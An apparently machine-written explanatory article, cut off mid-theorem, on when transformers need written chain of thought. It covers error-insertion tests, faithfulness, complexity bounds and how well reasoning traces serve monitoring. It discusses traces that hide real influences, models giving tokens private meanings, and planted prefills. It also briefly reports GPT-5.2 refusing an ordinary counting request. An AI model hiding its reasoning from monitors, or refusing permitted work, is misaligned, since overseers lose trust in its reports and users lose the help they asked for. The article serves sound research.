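# When Transformers Need Their Written Reasoning, and What Inserted Errors Reveal

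## Written reasoning, single passes and the test of inserting an error

Chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a large language model writes before it gives its answer. Given a word problem, a model may list the quantities, add them up line by line and then state the total. A trace is one particular chain of thought, whether the model wrote all of it or an experimenter edited it. The practice began with prompts that told models to think step by step, which raised their scores on many problems. Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, to work through a problem in writing before they act or reply.

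Reasoning traces are mostly in plain language, so people can read them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes, recommended more work on automated systems that read traces and flag signs of misconduct. How reliable such a system is depends on whether the model uses the trace to reach its answer. The model may work out the answer in the trace, or it may settle the answer internally and then write plausible reasoning to go with it. One way to find out is to insert an error into the trace and see whether the answer becomes wrong, though researchers disagree about what the results mean.

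### How a late result gets back to an early layer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. From the last token's final vector, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks one. This run through the stack, called a forward pass, yields one new token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again on the longer text, a loop called autoregression.

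Information inside the stack travels in one direction. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, in a model with $L$ layers. Attention carries information upward: the vector at position $j$ in layer $\ell+1$ can draw on the vectors in layer $\ell$ at position $j$ and at every earlier position. Only one route leads back down:

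$$h_i^{L} \rightarrow p_i \rightarrow x_{i+1} \rightarrow h_{i+1}^{0}$$

Here $p_i$ is the list of probabilities for the next token and $x_{i+1}$ is the token the model picks. An early layer can use the last layer's results only through that token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000$ bits, or about 17.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives the example of Fred, who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In the early layers, the vector for "bank" mixes the riverside and financial meanings, and the river meaning becomes dominant only in the deep layers. The early layers cannot use that result when they process the following words, because it is available only higher in the stack. A later question about a cash machine can therefore trigger associations with money before processing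 reaches the layers where the river meaning is available. If the model writes "river bank", those words become input to the next pass, and every layer can use them.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer prompt makes the computation wider but not deeper. Depth grows only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input. In a model with 40 layers, a chain of operations that each depend on the previous one can run through at most 40 layers in a single forward pass. By the time the model has written 100 tokens, the longest such chain can run through 4,000. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the whole process as one large circuit built from copies of the same transformer, with each copy connected to the prompt and to the tokens from all the copies before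 it.

The kind of steps a task involves also matters. A single pass can apply a fixed list of operations in a fixed order. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single pass does poorly when each intermediate result determines which operation comes next and when to stop, because the pass cannot stop early or run longer. With written steps, the model can record partial results and take as many further steps as the problem requires.

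A task has serial necessity for a given model if the model cannot solve it reliably without computing intermediate results, writing them as tokens and reading them back. This depends on the model as well as the task, since a deeper or better-trained model may manage in its activations what a weaker one has to write down. Such unwritten work is called latent computation. For certain tasks, complexity theory puts limits on what any transformer can do through latent computation alone.

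### Planting the error

An experimenter can make a model continue from an edited trace by prefilling, which means placing text in the model's own turn so that the model carries on from where the text stops. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for developers, gives an example in which a user asks for the model's favourite colour and the developer starts the reply with a sentence that breaks off after "it would be green because". The model then has to supply reasons for green. Prefilling works because the model is autoregressive, so each forward pass starts from the text so far, whoever wrote it.

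Beginning with its Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic rejects prefilled requests, which end in a partly written model turn, according to its *Prompting best practices*. Outside researchers therefore cannot run this form of the experiment on the company's current models, though earlier Claude models still accept prefills.

In the trace corruption test, an experimenter inserts an error into a trace and checks whether the answer changes. The test goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the version in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), the experimenter starts from a question that the model has answered correctly with a trace of several steps. The experimenter makes one step wrong, deletes everything after it, has the model continue from there and compares the new answer with the old one.

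Take a girl who has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The model writes that the total is 5 + 3 = 8. The experimenter changes the line so that she buys 7 more and the total is 5 + 7 = 12. Jia and Mu list three ways in which the model may go on:

- It writes that she now has 12 apples. This is propagation: the model follows the inserted error to a wrong answer.
- It writes that she has 8 apples and never mentions the 7. This is silent recovery.
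- It writes "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7" and arrives at 8. This is explicit correction.

Propagation is the easiest of these outcomes to score, because the final answer is wrong. But a model can answer incorrectly for reasons unrelated to the inserted error, so a careful experimenter also checks that the continuation uses the false figure. Telling silent recovery from explicit correction requires a judgment about the text. When Jia and Mu had a language model make that judgment, the proportion of cases it put in each category changed greatly with the wording of its instructions.

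In the apple problem, the words "3 more" are still in the input when the model continues, so it can recover just by looking back at the question and adding two small numbers. An error in the fortieth step of a long calculation may be much harder to recover from.

### Need, use and faithfulness

Discussions of written reasoning often run together three questions:

- Need: could the model have reached the answer without the trace? Experimenters investigate this by making the model answer at once, or by replacing the trace with something that does not depend on its content.
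- Use: does the text of the trace affect the answer? The corruption test bears on this directly.
- Faithfulness: does the trace reflect the computation that produced the answer?

Jia and Mu state that their test concerns the link from trace to answer and does not establish whether the trace reflects the model's internal computation.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four conditions. The steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would affect the answer. The conclusion must depend causally on the steps, not on some other factor that the steps disguise. The trace must be complete, disclosing every critical cause but not necessarily every internal operation. It should also be sound by ordinary standards of reasoning, though the paper applies this condition less strictly because a model can reason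 badly and report that reasoning accurately. The corruption test is close to a direct test of relevance. It reveals much less about completeness, because an experimenter can corrupt every line of a trace in turn and still learn nothing about a cause that appears in none of them.

The three questions can have different answers. A model that follows the planted figure to 12 apples has used its trace, although it hardly needed one to add 5 and 3. A model can also fail to use what it has written. Mozer and colleagues describe a game in which Gemini 3, in its thinking mode, had to pick a secret number between 1 and 100. It wrote in its trace that it had chosen 42. When the user later guessed 42, the model replied "lower", although the number was still part of its input.

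Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, studied a more serious case, medical diagnosis. They gave models patient records with symptoms, laboratory values and personal characteristics. They counted written reasoning as necessary for a diagnosis if the model gave that diagnosis with a probability below 1% when made to answer without reasoning first. They then compared how often the model found the right diagnosis with a given attribute in the record ($p_1$) and without it ($p_0$). The fraction $(p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the attribute influenced. If a model is right in 50 of 100 runs when the record gives the patient's sex, and in 40 of 100 when it does not, then sex influenced at least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20%.

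Among the correct answers for which the trace was necessary, the bound was 19% for patient sex and 24% for one clinical attribute. The traces almost never named either as an influence. Sex may be a valid medical reason for a diagnosis, but a reader of the trace would not learn that it affected the answer. The method cannot identify which individual answers the attribute affected, so the finding applies to the set of traces as a whole.

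Bürger and colleagues explain how a model can need its written reasoning and still leave an important influence out of it. A model might need its trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account within a single forward pass, without writing it down. The trace would then be necessary for the answer but not faithful, because a faithful trace includes every important influence on the answer.

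Even the part of the work that goes through the trace may not be readable. He and colleagues note that their theorems on necessity hold whether or not people can understand the trace. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings, but they think current models mostly do not, because training on human text inclines them to use written reasoning much as people do.

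### The hypothesis in both directions

Lanham and colleagues found that answers changed most often on two reasoning-heavy tasks, and suggested that models may lean more on the trace where they can do little without it. Stated strictly, the idea has two halves:

1. If the trace was necessary, an inserted error propagates.
2. If an inserted error propagates, the trace was necessary.

If a model cannot produce an intermediate result internally, the argument goes, it has only the written one to work with, so an error there carries into everything built on it. But the question and the earlier steps are usually still in the text, and the model may be able to redo the one damaged step even if it could never have done the whole task unaided. A model that can do the sum internally is expected to do so and ignore the false figure, but it may simply go along with what is written in its own turn.

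Neither half of the prediction implies the other. If the first holds, a recovery shows that the trace was not needed, and readers should be wary of assuming that the answer was produced there. If the second holds, propagation shows that the model needed the trace, which is the assurance someone monitoring it would want. Because experiments measure rates, the prediction in practice is that propagation should be common on tasks where accuracy without a trace is low, and rare where it is high.

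In an arithmetic problem about buttons from *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), GPT-4o-mini accepted a wrong intermediate number without comment and carried it through to a wrong answer. The model plainly used its written reasoning in this case, but finding out whether it needed that reasoning would require separately measuring how well it does without it.

### Two readings of an ignored error

If the model instead reaches the right answer despite the error, some researchers see that as a bad sign. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for faithfulness, treats an unchanged answer as a hint that the altered step played no part in the real reasoning. Korbak and colleagues likewise write that if answers rarely change, the trace could be more of a performance.

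Barez and colleagues apply this reading to mistakes that models make on their own. In their example, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It wrongly computes the hypotenuse as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides and gets the correct perimeter of 30. Following the written steps would have given 33. The 13 must have come from computation missing from the trace, and they count this against the trace's relevance, completeness and soundness.

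Studies of faithfulness give a model a lower score when its answer stays the same after an error is inserted, but other researchers count this as a success. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) alters single steps in traces that models wrote themselves, and treats a return to the correct answer as robustness. *Fragile Thoughts* likewise describes propagation of an error as a failure to recognise mistakes, and reports an average accuracy drop of 18% after mathematical errors. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026), which studies methods that shrink the memory a model keeps of earlier tokens, inserts a wrong answer into the trace and gives a higher "fidelity" score when the final answer stays the same.

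Both readings can be right about the same event, because one judges the trace as an account of where the perimeter came from and the other judges the model's behaviour. A trace that contains 16 is a defective account, but any user would still want the model to arrive at 30, particularly if the false figure had come from a faulty tool or a tampered document.

Silent recovery is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning when the experimenter inserted the error. It shows that the edited trace doesn't account for the answer, but the original trace may still have been accurate. The model may have computed 5 + 3 = 8 just as it wrote, then computed it again when the line changed. Jia and Mu accept that a model can often recover silently even if its traces correctly reflect its internal computation. Explicit correction is less of a problem because the trace includes the repair.

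A model may also recover because the planted text looks out of place. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using statements of preference instead of arithmetic. When prompted, Claude Opus 4.5 detected prefills that went against its preferences in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false alarms. Models often drifted back towards their usual answer without reporting that any text was foreign. If the same happens with a planted arithmetic error, a silent recovery may be partly a reaction to the editing, and therefore weak evidence of how the model treats reasoning it wrote itself.

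## Which problems a transformer cannot solve without intermediate tokens

Theorists can show that, for some tasks, no transformer with a fixed number of layers will answer correctly on all long inputs in a single forward pass, however it is trained. Most of these proofs assume a conjecture that specialists widely believe but nobody has proved.

### Circuits and their depth

The proofs compare transformers with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates that takes bits as input and outputs a yes or a no. Each gate computes the AND, OR or NOT of its inputs. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output. If every gate computes as soon as its inputs are ready, depth measures how long the circuit takes and size measures the total work.

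One circuit handles inputs of one length only. Theorists therefore study families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length $n$, and ask how size and depth grow with $n$. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the field, prefer circuits to the older ranking of grammars and automata as a yardstick, because a transformer also works in a fixed number of parallel stages. Three classes of circuits matter most, and all of them allow size to grow only polynomially with $n$:

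- AC0: the depth is constant, so it is the same for ten bits as for a million. AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs.
- TC0: the depth is again constant, but the circuit may also use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates let a circuit count.
- NC1: each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$. Doubling the input adds a fixed number of levels.

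Two larger classes come from ordinary step-by-step computation. L contains the problems that a program can solve with an amount of working memory proportional to $\log n$, and P contains those that it can solve in polynomial time. Each class contains the one before it:

$$\mathrm{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathrm{L} \subseteq \mathrm{P}$$

Theorists have proved that AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0. They believe the later classes also differ from each other, but have not proved it.

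### From a forward pass to a circuit

Most of the theory assumes log precision, meaning that each number inside the transformer has a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. That is just enough to name a position in the input or to count up to $n$. A circuit can then imitate a forward pass piece by piece:

1. The starting vector of each token depends only on the token and its position, so a small fixed circuit can produce it.
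2. Attention compares pairs of positions. There are about $n^2$ pairs, but the circuit can handle them all at once, and multiplying short numbers takes constant depth with majority gates.
3. Attention then takes a weighted average over up to $n$ vectors. This is the step that requires counting. TC0 circuits can add $n$ numbers and divide by the total, while AC0 circuits cannot.
4. The small network after attention performs a fixed number of operations on each vector separately.

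Each layer becomes a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size. The number of layers does not depend on $n$, so the stacked circuits still have constant depth. Any yes-or-no problem that such a transformer solves in one pass is therefore in TC0.

The third step has a gap. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that earlier proofs add up all the terms exactly and round once at the end, whereas computers round after each addition. Rounding after each addition makes the result depend on the order of the terms, so the circuit cannot freely regroup them. Li and colleagues proved that the TC0 limit still holds for fixed-point numbers, but left open whether it holds for log-precision floating-point numbers.

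The limit is tighter at constant precision, where the number of bits stays the same however long the input grows. Li and colleagues proved that a constant-precision transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in AC0. On long enough inputs, it cannot even tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They mention BF16, a 16-bit format that the language model Llama 2 uses and that has no number between 256 and 258. If a model adds up ones in this format and rounds ties downwards, the total stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256.

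### Sums and permutations

Two tasks that look alike fall on different sides of the TC0 line. The first is adding a list of numbers modulo $m$, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by $m$. With $m = 7$ and the list 3, 5, 6, 2, a person working from left to right gets 3, 1, 0 and 2, computing each result from the one before. But the order of the numbers doesn't affect the answer, so a transformer can instead average the whole list with attention, recover the sum from the average, and take the remainder in the small network that follows. This takes the same number of layers however long the list is.

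In the other task, each item in the list is an instruction for rearranging five objects. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two positions and then the second and third gives BCADE, but the same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. Knowing how often each instruction occurs is therefore no longer enough to determine the result. The 120 possible rearrangements form the group S5, and the 60 that consist of an even number of swaps form the group A5. Composing a list of rearrangements is called the word problem of the group. Li and colleagues state it as a yes-or-no question about whether the whole list returns every object to its starting position.

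The order matters here, but the grouping does not:

$$((g_1 g_2)\, g_3)\, g_4 = (g_1 g_2)(g_3 g_4)$$

With 1,024 permutations, a circuit can combine neighbours into 512 products, combine those into 256, and finish after ten rounds. Working from left to right would take 1,023 steps, each dependent on the one before. Each round only requires lookups in a 120 × 120 table, so the depth grows with $\log n$ and the task lies in NC1. Whether a task is serial depends on how quickly its shortest chain of dependent steps grows under the best possible regrouping, so a long input or a long page of working is not evidence that the task is serial.

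A cleverer regrouping probably could not bring the ten rounds down to a constant number, because of a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986. The word problem of S5 is NC1-complete, which means that very simple circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of permutations of five objects. The translation represents "false" by the identity permutation, which moves nothing, and "true" by a cycle through all five objects. For suitable cycles $a$ and $b$, the product $a\,b\,a^{-1}b^{-1}$ is again a cycle through all five. Replacing either $a$ or $b$ with the identity makes the whole product the identity, so these four factors compute an AND. Repeating this through a circuit of depth $d$ gives a list of roughly $4^d$ factors, which is polynomial in $n$ when $d$ grows like $\log n$. A constant-depth method for long lists of permutations would therefore solve everything in NC1 at constant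 depth, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

The construction needs at least five objects. The 24 permutations of four objects form a solvable group, which breaks down into a few commutative layers. Averaging works on each layer in turn, so the word problem for this group stays inside TC0. A5 is the smallest group that is not solvable.

### How much a given number of written steps adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured the power of a transformer by how many tokens it may write before answering. If $t(n)$ is that number, then

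$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

On the left are the problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a step-by-step computer, can solve in $t(n)$ steps. On the right are those it can solve with about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory. The consequences depend on how $t(n)$ grows:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a fixed-depth, log-precision transformer can solve | Example |
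|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Sum modulo $m$ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems in L (Merrill and Sabharwal); only TC0 with fixed-point numbers (Li and colleagues) | Merrill and Sabharwal found no task where this many steps help |
| About $n$ | All regular languages, and nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ time | Composing permutations |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P | Evaluating a circuit |

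Regular languages are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading of the input. Composing permutations of five objects is one of them, since 120 states are enough. A transformer can decide whether one point in a network can reach another along one-way links if it has a quadratic number of intermediate tokens.

Li and colleagues give a simple argument for why a few tokens add so little. If a model writes ten binary tokens, there are only 1,024 possible traces. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the model would have written at that point. When the number of tokens grows like $\log n$, the number of possible traces stays polynomial and the depth stays constant. With $n$ tokens there are at least $2^n$ traces, so this method would need an exponentially large circuit.

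For longer traces, Li and colleagues proved that a constant-depth, constant-precision transformer that writes $T$ tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve. Each token is the output of one gate. The model's encoding of each position stores the type of the next gate and which earlier values it takes as input. Attention retrieves those values, the small network computes the gate, and the model writes the result as a 0 or a 1. Suppose a circuit negates its first input and then takes the AND of the result and its second input. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate. Once a value is written, the next pass can read it at the lowest layer, so a deep circuit needs no more layers than a shallow one.

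Merrill and Sabharwal simulate a Turing machine instead, with one token per step. The transformer has nowhere to store the machine's tape, so each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the symbol at the machine's current position, the model works out that position from the past moves, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote. Attention produces averages rather than sums, so position 3 appears as 3/6 at step six and as 3/10 at step ten. The construction pairs these values with 1/6 and 1/10 respectively, then applies the transformer's normalisation, which discards overall scale and so makes the two pairs identical.

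Both results show that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation for the simulation, though their upper limits hold without either. Li and colleagues allow a different set of weights for every input length and store the circuit's wiring in the model, which is not how anyone trains a language model.

A model could in principle catch an inserted error in its trace for the sum by recomputing the total from the question in a single pass. If TC0 and NC1 differ, it could not do the same for a long list of permutations, because checking the written arrangement against the whole list is the word problem again. It could still compare each written arrangement with the previous one, which takes one lookup.

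### Small transformers on serial tasks

Li and colleagues tested the predictions by training small transformers from scratch for up to a million steps, with 64 fresh examples per step. Their four tasks were sums modulo a number, permutations of five objects, iterated squaring and circuit evaluation. Iterated squaring repeatedly squares a number modulo $p$. Starting from 3 with $p = 7$, the results are 2, 4, 2 and so on. Cryptographers rely on versions of this task for which they know no parallel shortcut. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, so a constant-depth method for it would put all of P inside TC0.

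Some models learned to give only the answer, and others learned to write out the partial results first. Training on partial results also gives a model more to learn from, so Li and colleagues added "hint" models as a control. These learned to predict the partial results at positions in the input but could not write them down and read them back.

On permutations, accuracy without written steps mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote the partial compositions solved the task. With written steps, a single layer was enough for iterated squaring. Written steps also helped a lot on circuit evaluation, especially in shallow models. On sums modulo 7, by contrast, they helped mainly on longer lists, as the theory predicts. Shallow models with hints could handle moderately long lists without written steps.

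The squaring result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and colleagues used prime numbers below 1,000 for $p$ and concede that their version does not meet the conditions of the hardness assumption. Fermat's little theorem offers a shortcut when the modulus is prime, so a shallow method may exist, and models without a trace may have failed only because training never found it.

### How short the working can be

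*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how many written steps a task requires when every attention head in a simplified transformer looks at exactly one position. The proofs do not depend on any unproved conjecture. The central theorem states that if such a model can solve a problem with a trace that grows more slowly than the input, then it is possible to fix a small fraction of the input bits so that the answer is settled, whatever the remaining bits are.

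The fixed bits are chosen so that the attention heads attend to them. Each internal value then depends on at most $c$ of the remaining bits, where $c$ does not grow with the input length. With $H$ heads, $L$ layers and a trace of $T$ tokens, fixing another $c \cdot H \cdot L \cdot T$ bits determines every token in the trace. If $T$ grows more slowly than the input length, most of the bits are still free, but changing them can no longer change the answer.

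Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, does not behave like that. As long as a single bit is free, the answer is open. Any trace for parity must therefore grow at least in proportion to the input, and writing the parity of each successive prefix achieves this. Amiri and colleagues derived similar bounds for three more tasks:

- Multiplying two $n$-bit numbers needs at least on the order of $n$ tokens, because the middle digits of the product depend on so much of the input. A method based on the Fourier transform needs about $n \log n$, far fewer than the $n^2$ of school multiplication.
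- Finding the median of $n$ numbers needs on the order of $n$ tokens.
- Deciding whether one point in a network can reach another needs a number of tokens proportional to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points.

If a regular language is in AC0, the model needs no trace; otherwise, the trace must grow at least linearly. Both running tasks need at least linear traces in this model, because an attention head that looks at only one position cannot average.

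*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different bottleneck, the amount of information that can move through the model while it produces one token. It represents this limit with an abstract model called a "bounded attention prefix oracle", or BAPO. Wherever the input is split in two, the computation on the second part can use only an $a$-bit summary of the first part and $b$ tokens looked up individually from it. A problem is easy if fixed values of $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of every length.

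Majority, the question of whether a string has more ones than zeros, is hard in this sense because the summary would have to carry a count that grows with the input. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that majority needs a trace at least proportional to the input length. Their proof constructs pairs of inputs that have different answers but look identical to the model at every step of a short trace, so the model writes the same trace for both and gets one wrong. They also proved linear lower bounds for deciding reachability in a network and for finding two numbers in a list that add up with the last number to zero modulo $m$. Some hard problems need fewer tokens. If every item in a list points to another item, the model can follow the pointers $k$ times with $k$ tokens, however long the list is.

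The two simplified models give different results for parity. Parity needs a linear trace under hard attention but none in the BAPO model, where one bit can summarize the parity of everything before the cut. Composing permutations is also easy in the BAPO model, since seven bits are enough to identify any of 120 arrangements. Majority needs a linear trace in the BAPO model, even though a single gate computes it in TC0. A BAPO bound is therefore a limit on communication, and the model allows any amount of serial work on either side of the cut. For a task that is serial in the sense of depth, permutations are a better choice than majority.

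Tomlinson and colleagues also tested commercial models on their three tasks, with 500 problems at each size from 5 to 101. With reasoning off, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 quickly fell to the level of guessing. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and number-matching problems. On easy tasks such as finding a maximum, models were nearly perfect without reasoning, and token use did not grow with problem size when reasoning was on.

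These models often wrote more than they had to. When Tomlinson and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reason in its visible output instead, limits of 50 and 100 words were too low for the larger problems, but 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on reachability and number matching at size 101. Longer traces on larger problems are consistent with the lower bounds, but this does not mean that every token was necessary.

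### Why parity is hard in practice

Parity, the sum of a string's bits modulo 2, is in TC0, and log-precision transformers can represent it without written steps. But transformers trained on it in the ordinary way fail on long strings unless they learn to write out intermediate results.

Amiri and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at an input is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity's average sensitivity over all strings of length $n$ is $n$. The average for the AND of $n$ bits is close to zero, since flipping one bit of nearly any string leaves the answer unchanged. An earlier theorem by Hahn and Rofin shows that a transformer can represent highly sensitive functions only at very sharp minima, which are weight settings where a slight change ruins the result. Training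 rarely finds such settings for long inputs. Written steps remove the problem because each new token depends only on the previous parity and one more bit.

Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of strings of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when they wrote the parity of every prefix, or of every second or third prefix, but failed when the gaps were larger. These small models could therefore do about three consecutive steps without writing, although in theory a transformer can do the whole task in a single pass.

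A trained model can need intermediate tokens for a task that the same architecture with different weights could solve without them. This need matters as much to whether an inserted error spreads as one that follows from a theorem.

### Limits of the theorems

The claim that permutations require written steps at log precision depends on TC0 and NC1 being different. As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question, which a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would have settled. Such statements now go out of date quickly. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) described AI-generated proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue of P differing from NP. He also mentioned that the two companies had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how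 long certain logic problems take to solve. Wide belief in a hardness assumption is evidence for it, but that refutation is a reason to keep conditional results separate from unconditional ones.

If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, constant-depth threshold circuits could compose permutations, and we could no longer use circuit depth to argue that log-precision transformers need intermediate tokens for the task. The results for constant precision would still hold, because theorists have proved that AC0 contains neither parity nor the word problem of S5. The bounds for hard attention and for BAPOs would also hold, though they concern simplified models.

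The theorems are also asymptotic. They fix the number of layers and let the input grow, so they show that a given transformer must fail from some length onwards, but they don't identify that length. Ten rounds of pairing would handle 1,024 permutations, and the theory allows for a model with dozens of layers that could carry out ten rounds. Determining how much current models do within a single pass requires measurement. The theorems also concern the worst case. A model counts as failing at a given length if it gets one input of that length wrong, though it could still be right on most of them, so claims about average accuracy need other arguments.

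A short, correct trace also doesn't help if the model doesn't write it. Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-5.2, with its internal reasoning switched off, to count the ones in a string step by step. It often refused or gave a wrong total without writing the steps. With internal reasoning on, it solved these problems almost perfectly.

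## What happens to accuracy when the whole trace is erased

Erasing a trace means replacing all of it with something that does not depend on its content. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer that answers in one pass must fail on some long lists of permutations, but a model that failed on one list in a trillion would look perfect in any experiment. Predicting the result of erasure therefore requires a limit on average accuracy. He and colleagues derived such a limit and tested it by erasing the traces of small and large models.

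### The ceiling of a task

Call the constant-depth circuits of TC0 shallow. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on inputs of length $n$:

$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s)=\sup_{C}\ \Pr_{x}\,[\,C(x)=y(x)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a random input, $y(x)$ is its correct answer, and $C$ ranges over circuits of depth at most $d$ and size at most $n^s$, which may use random bits. We have to fix $d$ and $s$ before the input length $n$, because a large enough circuit could store every answer for any single length.

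He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits gets every input right. This is the worst-case notion that Li and colleagues used.
- It is average-case serial if every shallow circuit fails on at least some fixed fraction of long inputs.
- It is maximally serial if shallow circuits do no better than guessing on long inputs, apart from a negligible margin.

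The first degree does not imply the second. Suppose the task is to multiply a list of permutations from A5, and nearly every list has at most three non-identity entries. A shallow circuit can find those entries by counting and look up their product. If all other lists together have probability at most $2^{-n}$, the circuit is right with probability at least $1-2^{-n}$. The task is still inherently serial, because every shallow circuit fails on some of the rare lists, but a model could do without its trace on practically every list it met.

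When the lists are uniformly random, the degree depends on the group:

| Group | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling for long lists | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 (sums modulo 60) | 1/60 | 1 | Not serial |
| A4 × Z5 (a solvable group of 60 elements) | 1/60 | 1 | Not serial |
| S5 | 1/120 | About 1/60 | Average-case serial |
| A5 | 1/60 | About 1/60 | Maximally serial |

In S5, a shallow circuit can count the odd permutations in the list to determine whether the product is even or odd. This rules out half of the 120 candidates, and the circuit guesses among the other 60. A5 has no such partial shortcut.

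The ceilings for S5 and A5 depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. He et al. use a slightly stronger form, in which shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large input length, not just at infinitely many. The average-case result for A5 goes back to Miles and Viola (2012). *Shielding circuits with groups* used the difficulty of computing products in A5 to protect circuits against attackers who can observe part of the computation.

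He and colleagues prove the A5 ceiling by disguising the input. Pick random elements $r_0, \dots, r_n$ of the group, then multiply the $i$-th element of the list by $r_{i-1}^{-1}$ on the left and by $r_i$ on the right. The random factors between neighbours cancel in the product. For a list of three elements $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$(r_0^{-1}\,a\,r_1)(r_1^{-1}\,b\,r_2)(r_2^{-1}\,c\,r_3) = r_0^{-1}\,(abc)\,r_3$$

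The disguised list is uniformly random no matter what the original was, and anyone who knows the first and last random elements can recover the original product from the disguised one. Suppose a shallow circuit did better than guessing on random lists. It could process many disguised copies of one difficult list in parallel, and a second shallow circuit could pick the product that best fits the pattern of results. Together the two circuits would solve every list at constant depth, which contradicts the assumption.

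At constant precision, the argument doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. "Shallow" then means AC0, and the highest possible accuracy on the parity of a random string is almost exactly one half.

### The three theorems

He and colleagues prove three theorems that apply to every transformer, however anyone trained it. The first, Necessity, states that accuracy after erasing cannot exceed the ceiling. Suppose a model has written out 128 running products for a list from A5, and an experimenter replaces them with 128 dots. The proof goes as follows:

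1. The model wrote the products over 128 passes, but the dots do not depend on them, so that work has no influence on the answer.
2. A shallow circuit can produce the replacement from the question alone. This holds for dots, random tokens and a repetition of the question.
3. The model reads the question and the replacement in one forward pass, which is also a shallow circuit.

Two shallow circuits run in sequence form another shallow circuit, so the ceiling still applies. An answer of a few tokens adds only a few more passes, so the depth stays constant. The argument fails if the model can write at length after the replacement, because its answer then contains a new trace.

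A task's need for the written trace only sets an upper limit on accuracy after the trace is erased. On A5, this limit means that an accurate model must fall to about 1/60 once the list is long enough. On sums modulo 60, the limit is 1, so a model might lose any amount of its accuracy, from none to all of it.

The Depth theorem concerns imitation. Suppose a shallow procedure writes traces that resemble the model's own, and let $\eta$ be the average total variation distance between the two. For a given question, this is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of traces. Then

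$$\text{accuracy} - \text{ceiling} \le \eta$$

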